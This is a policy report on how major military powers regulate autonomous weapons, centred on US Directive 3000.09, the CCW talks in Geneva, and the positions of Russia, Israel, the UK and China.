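# Major military powers' policies on autonomous weapons, including US DoD Directive 3000.09

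## What an autonomous weapon is and where states negotiate about it

An autonomous weapon system, in the broadest common usage, is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input once a person has activated it. As of December 2026, no treaty regulates these weapons as a class, so they are subject only to the general law of war and any rules each state has set for its own forces. The United States has published its rules in detail in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Those rules are under revision after President Donald Trump ordered an update in June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. A conference there in November 2026 extended the talks by two years without a commitment to binding rules,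 according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and Israel all have a declared policy on autonomous weapons, and all five take part in the Geneva talks. They disagree partly over terminology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition.

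### From search to attack

To attack a target that moves or hides, a soldier with a rifle searches an area, identifies what is in it, selects a target, and strikes. An autonomous weapon uses sensors and software to do all four after a person has decided to use it and switched it on.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, describes how an autonomous weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals. Software compares the measurements with a "target profile", a stored description of a type of target, for instance the infrared signature of a kind of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore knows the profile, but not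 which object will match it, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine has a crude sensor and a very crude target profile (anything heavy enough to set it off), and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The US directive excludes them.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. A weapon that only steers itself, or stays locked on to a target someone has picked, does not meet this definition. Software that helps people decide what to strike is also outside the scope of the ICRC's paper. However, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should now count as a weapon system in its own right, whatever munition carries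 out the strike.

### Three weapons, three degrees of autonomy

The gunner of a fire-and-forget anti-tank missile, such as the American Javelin, searches for and recognises a tank, locks the missile on to it and fires. The missile then tracks the tank and steers towards it while the gunner takes cover. A person has therefore chosen the target before the missile starts guiding itself. The Congressional Research Service explains that the US classes certain guided missiles of this type as semi-autonomous weapons.

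A warship's close-in defence system can select its own targets. An anti-ship missile flying just above the waves may leave the crew only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to approve each shot. The crew of a ship with the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can therefore switch it to automatic mode when they expect an attack. It then searches for fast objects approaching the ship and fires on them, while a person watches and can stop it. The ICRC treats such defences as autonomous weapons. It says armed forces mostly confine autonomous weapons to targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time.

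Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Israel Aerospace Industries built it to knock out air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew programs the search area and the types of radar to look for. The Harpy flies to the area and circles while its passive seeker scans for radar signals. When a signal matches one of the programmed types, the drone dives on the source and explodes. If the radar shuts down in time, the drone can break off and resume circling. If it finds no target, it destroys itself.

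People decide, then, to attack enemy radars of certain types, in a certain area, over a certain period. Nobody picks the individual radar and nobody approves the dive. The crew need not even know that a radar is there. On the other hand the target is always an object, and one of a military kind, although its operators may well be sitting beside it. The seeker responds to radar emissions and to nothing else, so a bus full of civilians next to the antenna would make no difference to the dive. The Harpy could do all this in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. (The Harop, a later relative, carries a camera through which an operator can direct the attack, and is a different case.)

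A weapon's place on this scale depends on the rules for its use as well as its hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on whether to engage. Without that rule, the same drone would move from the Javelin's end of the scale towards the Harpy's. An inspector who took the drone apart might not be able to tell which rule its users follow, which would make a treaty harder to verify.

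### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs every attack, whatever the weapon. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Its rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

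All three rules call for judgement about a particular situation, and an autonomous weapon requires that judgement to be made earlier. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, though it concedes that lawyers disagree about when an "attack" starts. On that view, the commander must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. The difficulty depends mostly on the target. A tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature and will still be one two hours later. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian service by the afternoon. People are the hardest case, because a fighter who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected at once, and a stored target profile is poorly suited to detecting that change.

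By this reasoning, the Harpy does well on distinction, because its crew can be fairly sure that whatever it hits will be a radar of the right type. It does less well on proportionality, because the crew cannot be sure who will be near the radar.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom, Russia and China are parties to the protocol. Israel has neither signed nor ratified it. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

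Article 36 legal reviews are a limited check on autonomous weapons. Each state conducts its own reviews, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the results. Reviewers must be able to predict how a weapon will behave, which is difficult if it uses machine learning to choose targets. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if later software changes alter how it selects or engages targets. States also disagree on what existing law requires of these weapons, so two conscientious reviewers can reach opposite conclusions about the same one. The ICRC concludes that reviews are essential but cannot replace limits agreed between states.

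### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. All of its prohibitions are in separate protocols, and a state must accept at least two of them to join. Protocol I covers fragments that X-rays cannot detect, Protocol II covers mines and booby traps, Protocol III covers incendiary weapons, Protocol IV covers blinding lasers, and Protocol V covers unexploded munitions left after a war. Rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

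Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the detailed work on what are called lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Despite its name, the group is a meeting of government delegations, open to any party to the convention. It can discuss, draft and report, but only the parties can decide to adopt a protocol or open negotiations on one, either at their yearly meeting or at a review conference, held about every five years. The group's main product has been a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised from round to round. In March 2026 ThePrint reported that this text dealt with systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, and that it proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over them.

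The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision, whether on procedure or substance. On 16 November 2026, the opening day of the latest review conference, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, as reported in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Treaty supporters put up with the veto in the CCW because all five powers are parties to the convention. A protocol adopted there would at least have passed without their objection, though each could still decline to ratify it. The alternative is to negotiate outside the convention. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines, but most states still found the rules too weak, and in 1997 they agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. States agreed a ban on cluster munitions in a similar way in 2008.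 Of the five powers, only the United Kingdom has joined either treaty. Negotiating without a veto can therefore produce stricter rules than the major military powers would allow in the CCW, but most of those powers may not join.

### What treaty supporters ask for

Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument midway through the November conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The best-known model for such an instrument has two tiers, described in the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as a ban on some systems and limits on the rest. It would leave many autonomous weapons legal.

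The ban would cover two kinds of weapon. One is the unpredictable kind, whose workings and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain; the ICRC expects many weapons that incorporate machine learning, and some drone swarms, to fall under it. The other is any autonomous weapon that targets people directly. For everything else the ICRC wants a set of restrictions:

- targets that are military objectives by nature, and no others
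- limits on how long the weapon operates, over how large an area, and how many strikes it can make
- use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- a person who can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time or, where that is not feasible, a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself

A ship's missile defence would meet the proposal's requirements fairly easily. The Harpy might too, although it is often cited as the textbook example of full autonomy. Its targets are military by nature, its behaviour is simple enough to predict, and it destroys itself if it finds nothing. The proposal would still restrict where and for how long an army could send it, and would probably rule out sending it to a city with air-defence radars on its outskirts.

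The proposed ban on targeting people rests on a legal argument and an ethical one. The legal argument is that no target profile can keep up with who is surrendering or wounded, though a defender of the technology can answer that sensors will improve. The ethical argument, which does not depend on sensors, is against leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR in *Killer robots* (2026) that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

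The ICRC cites blinding lasers as a precedent, which Protocol IV banned before their use became widespread. The comparison supports only part of the proposal. The ICRC says full compliance with that ban was possible because nobody had yet fielded the lasers. Armed forces, however, have used some autonomous weapons for decades. The comparison fits anti-personnel systems better, since those are not yet in wide use.

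Campaigners usually sum up their demand as "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36, named after the provision on weapons reviews, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, and the ICRC used it during the November conference in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The phrase has no settled meaning. It could require a person to approve each target, which would rule out the Harpy and every ship's gun in automatic mode. Both might be allowed under a second reading, in which a person only has to set tight limits beforehand and be able to step in. The ICRC's restrictions are a version of this second reading. The US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser still and does not require a person to control the weapon directly.

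The GGE's draft report of July 2026 already included some of the proposal. It prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it set out measures for human judgement and control. But it did not ban weapons that target people, and it dropped the limit to military objectives by nature that earlier versions contained. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for both the ban and the limit, but still urged states to open negotiations on the text as it stood. Its proposed ban would cover any system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same words that define an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty.

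## The United States: Directive 3000.09 from 2012 to the rewrite ordered in 2026

US policy assumes that an autonomous weapon can be lawful and useful. A drone that finds its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and a ship's gun in automatic mode fires sooner than a crew could. US officials argue that better sensors and software can also spare civilians. The Pentagon wants to prevent "unintended engagements", which Directive 3000.09 defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including more collateral damage than the law of war allows. The Pentagon relies on design rules, testing and review to prevent such engagements, but does not aim for zero risk. The directive's glossary calls for reducing them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging a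 target.

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it. A week after its release, the Federation of American Scientists quoted its stated purpose of making failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. The directive listed human error, software faults and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary at the time, approved a revised version on 25 January 2023, which Scharre went through in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

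### What the directive requires

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, though many people believe it does one or the other. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out that even the revised version does not forbid developing or deploying them.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that an operator watches and can stop still counts as autonomous, but the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator and time the shot, as long as a person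 decides what to attack.

Both kinds must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define the phrase. The Congressional Research Service explains that the US government regards it as flexible, with the right level depending on the weapon and the situation. Under this reading, a person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for radars may therefore have met the standard before the drone takes off.

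The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or request input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and give a trained operator a clear way to switch functions off.

Autonomous weapons also need the approval of senior officials, in a process known as senior review. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four categories:

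- semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (objects, not people) as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against materiel
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for instance electronic jamming

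Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and the Pentagon's acquisition rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt. None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, so such a weapon would go to senior review. The Pentagon could then approve it, whereas the ICRC would ban it.

### The three example weapons under the US rules

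The 2023 text includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. The first questions are whether an earlier approval covers the weapon and whether it is intended only for semi-autonomous use. The remaining questions cover the other exemptions. A weapon that fits no exemption goes to review.

The Javelin counts as semi-autonomous at the chart's first question because its gunner has picked the individual tank. The directive also counts some missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics and procedures make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. The classification of those missiles therefore depends on how well the crew follows its procedures.

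The Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, since it selects and engages incoming missiles without further input. It is exempt from the directive's senior review because a crew member supervises it, its targets are objects rather than people, and it defends a crewed ship against attacks that leave seconds to respond. The same gun on an uncrewed vessel would also be exempt, under the rule for defending such vessels.

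The US military would need senior review to develop and field a weapon like the Harpy. The Harpy does not qualify as semi-autonomous because its crew chooses types of radar, not a specific target group. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of tanks would be a specific target group, but a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", is not. The defensive exemptions do not cover a drone that searches for radars over enemy territory, and the exemption for non-lethal force does not cover an explosive weapon.

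Drones that can operate either autonomously or semi-autonomously, like the Altius, are harder to classify because the exemption depends on intended use. Such a drone needs review if the Pentagon intends to use its autonomous mode. If the Pentagon intends only semi-autonomous use, the drone is exempt, but the directive forbids commanders to use or modify it outside that exemption without specific approval.

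### The two senior reviews and the waiver

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Laboratory work and field experiments need no senior review, as Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, explained in Breaking Defense.

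At the development stage, reviewers mostly check designs and plans. The design must allow appropriate human judgement, keep attacks within the intended time and area, account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and limit the chance and consequences of failure. The developers also need a testing plan, a preliminary legal review and, if the weapon uses AI, a plan for following the Pentagon's AI principles.

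Before fielding, the developers must show the officials that the controls, training and doctrine let people exercise judgement and obey the law of war. They must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. They also need a completed legal review and a system for spotting changes in data or surroundings that could cause failures. Both reviews start again if a later version, even one created by a software update, differs so much in its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

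Before the 2023 revision, no part of the Pentagon had ever applied for a senior review, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. CSIS took this as proof that the process was demanding. It may also mean the exemptions covered nearly everything the armed services wanted at the time.

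The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The directive neither defines urgent need nor limits how long a waiver lasts. The waiver does not extend to the directive's separate requirements for testing, a legal review and compliance with the law of war.

### What changed in 2023

The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added the flow chart, the AI principles and the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It also set up a working group of Pentagon officials to support the senior reviewers and advise the armed services on whether a weapon needs review. The policy chief remained a reviewer, while the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaced the chairman in that role.

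The core of the policy stayed the same: the split between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the standard of appropriate human judgement, the two reviews and the waiver. Cyber weapons remained outside its scope. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered them. The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon replaced "human operator" with "operator", but this changes little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

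### Criticisms and replies

Human Rights Watch (2023), a founding member of Stop Killer Robots, called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. It objected that the Pentagon can waive the reviews and conducts them in secret, and that the rules do not bind the CIA, which has carried out its own drone strikes.

Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers under Directive 3000.09 to the congressional defence committees, including the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. An act passed in 2024 also requires yearly reports to Congress, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws make it harder for the Pentagon to use the waiver without Congress knowing, but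 they do little to inform the public, which still has no list of approved weapons.

The objection about the CIA is correct, but rewriting the directive would not address it, because the Pentagon cannot set rules for a separate agency. The president or Congress would have to do that. Horowitz's argument that other policies cover cyber weapons is also harder to extend to the CIA, because the agency has published no comparable rules.

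Defenders of the directive emphasize its reviews most. Horowitz stressed that a weapon must pass one before formal development and another before fielding, and CSIS argued that meeting each requirement takes considerable evidence. This answers the charge that the Pentagon could field such weapons casually, but not the objection that nobody should approve an autonomous weapon that targets people, however carefully tested.

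### The Political Declaration

In February 2023, three weeks after reissuing the directive, the United States presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague as its alternative to a treaty. States that endorse the declaration say they will carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train personnel, test systems, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is broader than the directive because it applies to military AI in general, but it bans no weapon and is not legally binding.

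By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including the United Kingdom and Israel but not Russia or China. A political declaration needs no consensus, so its supporters could agree on it within months. For the same reason, it puts no pressure on states that stay out, and those that joined can leave without breaking any law.

### "Any lawful use" and the 2026 memorandum

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" terms into its contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep exceptions in its contract for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law and its own rules already governed how it used AI, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military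 operations. In late February, after the two sides failed to agree, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

No US law requires a person to approve each strike, so more depends on the Pentagon's rules if suppliers cannot set limits of their own. On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews. The July article in Just Security, as its title suggests, argued for updating the directive's definitions without overhauling them.

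The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon had published no new text by late September, and whether it has issued one since is unconfirmed. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but the committees need not publish the notice. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest publicly known.

Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The command needs authorisation from Congress and is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

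### What Congress may add

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained to Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. The Senate Armed Services Committee addressed both points in its June draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions, which the committee's Republican majority accepted and which draw on bills by several Democrats, including Senator Mark Kelly.

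The Senate draft would write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. It would keep the phrase about human judgement but spell out part of what it requires. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have a fail-safe that returns them to manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. Read literally, this is stricter than the directive. A Harpy-type drone could pass senior review today even if nobody could recall it after launch, but the draft would apparently require a link to an operator, which an enemy could jam.

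The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but would forbid their use in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses, and make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, so it might struggle to do the work. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal, said that putting the directive into law was necessary but insufficient. He warned that human oversight could become "ceremonial" without ways to hold people accountable.

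None of this was law by late October. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats blocked the bill that month because they opposed the government's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong safeguards into the bill. What has happened to the autonomous-weapons provisions since then is unconfirmed.

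### Software that recommends targets

The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to software that sifts through drone footage, intercepted calls and other intelligence and recommends targets to an officer. If the officer approves a target and a guided missile strikes it, the missile is at most semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. Neither the missile nor the software needs the senior review that the directive requires for some autonomous weapons.

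This makes sense if the officer examines each recommendation. If an officer approves fifty in an hour, the software has in practice done most of the selecting, yet the directive treats both cases alike. Counting such software as a weapon system, as CSIS proposes, would at least bring it within the directive's scope.

The House committee's draft would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The provision covers planning and the choice of munitions as well as targets. Guidelines would give officers a standard to work to, but requiring them is much weaker than requiring three senior officials to approve the software before anyone uses it.

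## Russia, Israel, the United Kingdom and China: four other positions

Russia, Israel, the United Kingdom and China have published much less than the United States about how they approve autonomous weapons. Most of the evidence comes from papers and statements they prepared for the CCW talks in Geneva, so it shows more about what each government wants a treaty to leave unrestricted than about what its armed forces do. All four hold that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons and that the CCW is the right place to discuss them. They disagree about which weapons count as autonomous and what human control should mean.

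### Russia

In 2017 Russia warned the GGE that civilian and military autonomy use the same technology. In a passage quoted by the military news site SOFREP, Russia said it was "hardly acceptable" for the talks to restrict the benefits of autonomous technology.

In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition* (2018), Russia said its defence ministry defines an autonomous weapons system as unmanned equipment, "not a munition", that performs military or support tasks. That definition covers even equipment that an operator steers by remote control. Russia prefers a much narrower definition for the talks, and in 2024 it defined LAWS as "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator". It also wants to keep existing highly automated weapons out of any special category, and in 2018 it opposed discussing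 drones at all.

Russia's main argument is that automation makes weapons more accurate and so spares civilians. It says machines avoid mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by his "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Many of Russia's opponents would call those attitudes a safeguard, since a soldier who refuses to shoot a prisoner is acting on one. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Russia's definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which excludes existing weapons. In 2018 Russia complained that the talks were speculative because no LAWS were in operation, yet by 2024 it said it was "common knowledge" that LAWS could outperform human operators, a claim for which the only possible evidence comes from those existing weapons.

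Russia accepts that people must keep control of these weapons. The methods it lists include limiting the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and having a way to switch the weapon off in time. The ICRC asks for much the same things. But Russia wants each state to choose its own methods, and it rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" as political rather than legal.

Russia has barely changed its position on new law governing autonomous weapons. The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. In 2024 Russia called even talks on "rules of behaviour" premature. In September 2026 its delegate told a preparatory meeting that its position was unchanged and that the Group of Governmental Experts should remain a forum for discussion, according to an automatic transcript,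 the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Russia's definition of LAWS excludes munitions, which matters for its own arsenal. In Ukraine, Russian forces have made heavy use of the Lancet, a loitering munition that an operator normally guides by video. A later Lancet that picked its own targets would still be a munition, so the definition would not cover it.

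### Israel

Israel's clearest definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system is the one its delegation proposed to the GGE in March 2026: an integrated combination of weapons and "their integral technological components", designed to identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without intervention by a human operator. The wording comes from another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

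Each change from the chair's draft would narrow the category. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covered systems that "can" do these things, whereas Israel wanted to cover only those designed to do them. The draft also spoke of a "functionally integrated" combination. Israel objected that weapons use a great deal of outside information and that this phrase might cover equipment that is not part of the weapon. That worry is reasonable for navigation satellites, for example, but Israel's wording would probably also exclude separate software that recommends targets, even if an army relied on it for most of its strikes.

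Israel's legal argument is the most careful of the four. Its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General separated the rules of humanitarian law from concepts such as control, predictability and reliability, which may help people follow those rules. Israel said that no rule of international law requires "human control" as such, and that control is not an end in itself. In its view, the legal question is whether a particular use of a weapon is lawful, which depends on where and how a force uses it.

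Israel is right that the treaties contain no general requirement of human control, but this settles less than Israel suggests. Someone still has to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and a weapon may leave that person with too little information to do so. A rule about control would be one way to ensure that the person can make that judgement.

Israel (2019) told the GGE that human judgement would "always be an integral part" of any process involving LAWS and would apply throughout a weapon's life. This might require very little, since all the human judgement in using the Israeli-made Harpy comes before launch. Israel's statement is true of every weapon, because every weapon has designers and someone who decides to use it, so it does not help to tell a well-controlled weapon from a badly controlled one.

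Israel also argues that autonomous weapons can improve compliance with the law. In 2024 it called existing law sufficient for "any future use" of LAWS in armed conflict, and warned that initiatives outside the CCW could fragment the rules. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, so the existing law it relies on does not include that treaty's duty to review new weapons.

### The United Kingdom

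British military doctrine used to define fully autonomous weapons very narrowly. A doctrine publication, since withdrawn, described them as machines able "to understand higher-level intent" and to decide a course of action without depending on human oversight. Watts, who quotes the definition in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, objected that this standard might be unattainable and that many other states used different definitions. The campaign group Article 36 similarly complained in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that the definition covered only weapons that were not technically feasible. Britain could therefore promise never to build fully autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it might want.

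In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence began judging autonomous weapons by people's role rather than by the machine's intelligence. Its policy now requires "context-appropriate human involvement". The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* describes fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without such involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The UK says it has no such weapons, does not intend to develop any, and thinks no state should.

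Britain's promise on "fully autonomous" weapons is close to circular, because the ministry can decide that a weapon falls outside the definition whenever it considers the human involvement appropriate. Royal Navy ships carry the Phalanx, which in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the US directive. Ministers say that a fast air-defence system may need more autonomy than a weapon used in a city. If so, a crew member watching the gun may be all the involvement the context requires, and the Phalanx is not "fully autonomous" in the British sense. Britain also says that human involvement must produce "meaningful human control", the phrase Russia rejects, but it judges that control against its own policies and ethical principles as well as the law.

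A House of Lords committee examined this policy in 2023. Christian Enemark, a professor who gave evidence to the inquiry, said the government appeared to be "a bit of an international outlier" on definitions. In its December report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee urged ministers to define fully autonomous weapons as systems that can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force after activation, with no more input from an operator. It also wanted swift agreement on an international instrument that would prohibit systems unable to comply with humanitarian law.

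The UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) refused to adopt any official definition. It gave two main reasons:

- Others would treat a definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some systems, which would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine.
- A definition based on what a weapon can do would catch systems whose users never let them act autonomously.

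The second reason identifies a real difficulty, which also makes a dual-mode drone like the Altius hard to classify. The first reason has no bearing on whether the committee's definition was accurate. It amounts to an admission that the government preferred vagueness because precision might help a treaty's supporters.

The UK Ministry of Defence's internal rules, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, require confidence in an AI system to match the reliance people place on it. The officials responsible for the risk must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence supports that confidence, and must tell everyone involved in its operation about any serious uncertainty. The ministry sets no fixed scale of dependability. Unlike the US directive, the rules apply to military AI generally.

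Britain has neither endorsed a binding treaty nor refused one outright, as Russia has, and its policy has changed little. In 2024 it saw "no gap" in existing law and preferred agreed norms and a statement of best practice. In 2025, 42 states declared the GGE's draft ready for negotiation, and Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticised Britain for not joining them. That November an MP asked whether the government supported treaty negotiations in 2027. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, praised the GGE but did not say yes or no. In September 2026 the British delegate called for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but again did not ask for negotiations.

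Britain's armed forces are planning for more autonomy. In June 2025 Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, told the Commons that the country would use "dynamic networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems" (Hansard, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025).

### China

China is the only one of the four to have called for a treaty ban. In a December 2016 paper quoted by Lawfare, a national-security publication, it supported a binding protocol modelled on the one against blinding lasers. Its April 2018 paper left out that support, but a few days later its delegation told the GGE that China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development.

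The 2018 paper also described the weapons China had in mind. The essay *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes its five features:

- lethality, meaning a payload large enough to kill
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the whole task
- no means of ending the task once the weapon has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets
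- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected

Almost no real weapon has all five characteristics required by China's proposed ban. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop, that attacked anything it met and that kept changing in unforeseen ways. A traditional anti-personnel mine does not learn, but it has the other four characteristics, since it is lethal, needs no operator, cannot be called off and does not distinguish a soldier from a child. A drone swarm that learned as it fought would fall outside the ban if it had an off switch. Weapons that cannot distinguish between targets are already unlawful, so most of what China proposed to ban is already illegal.

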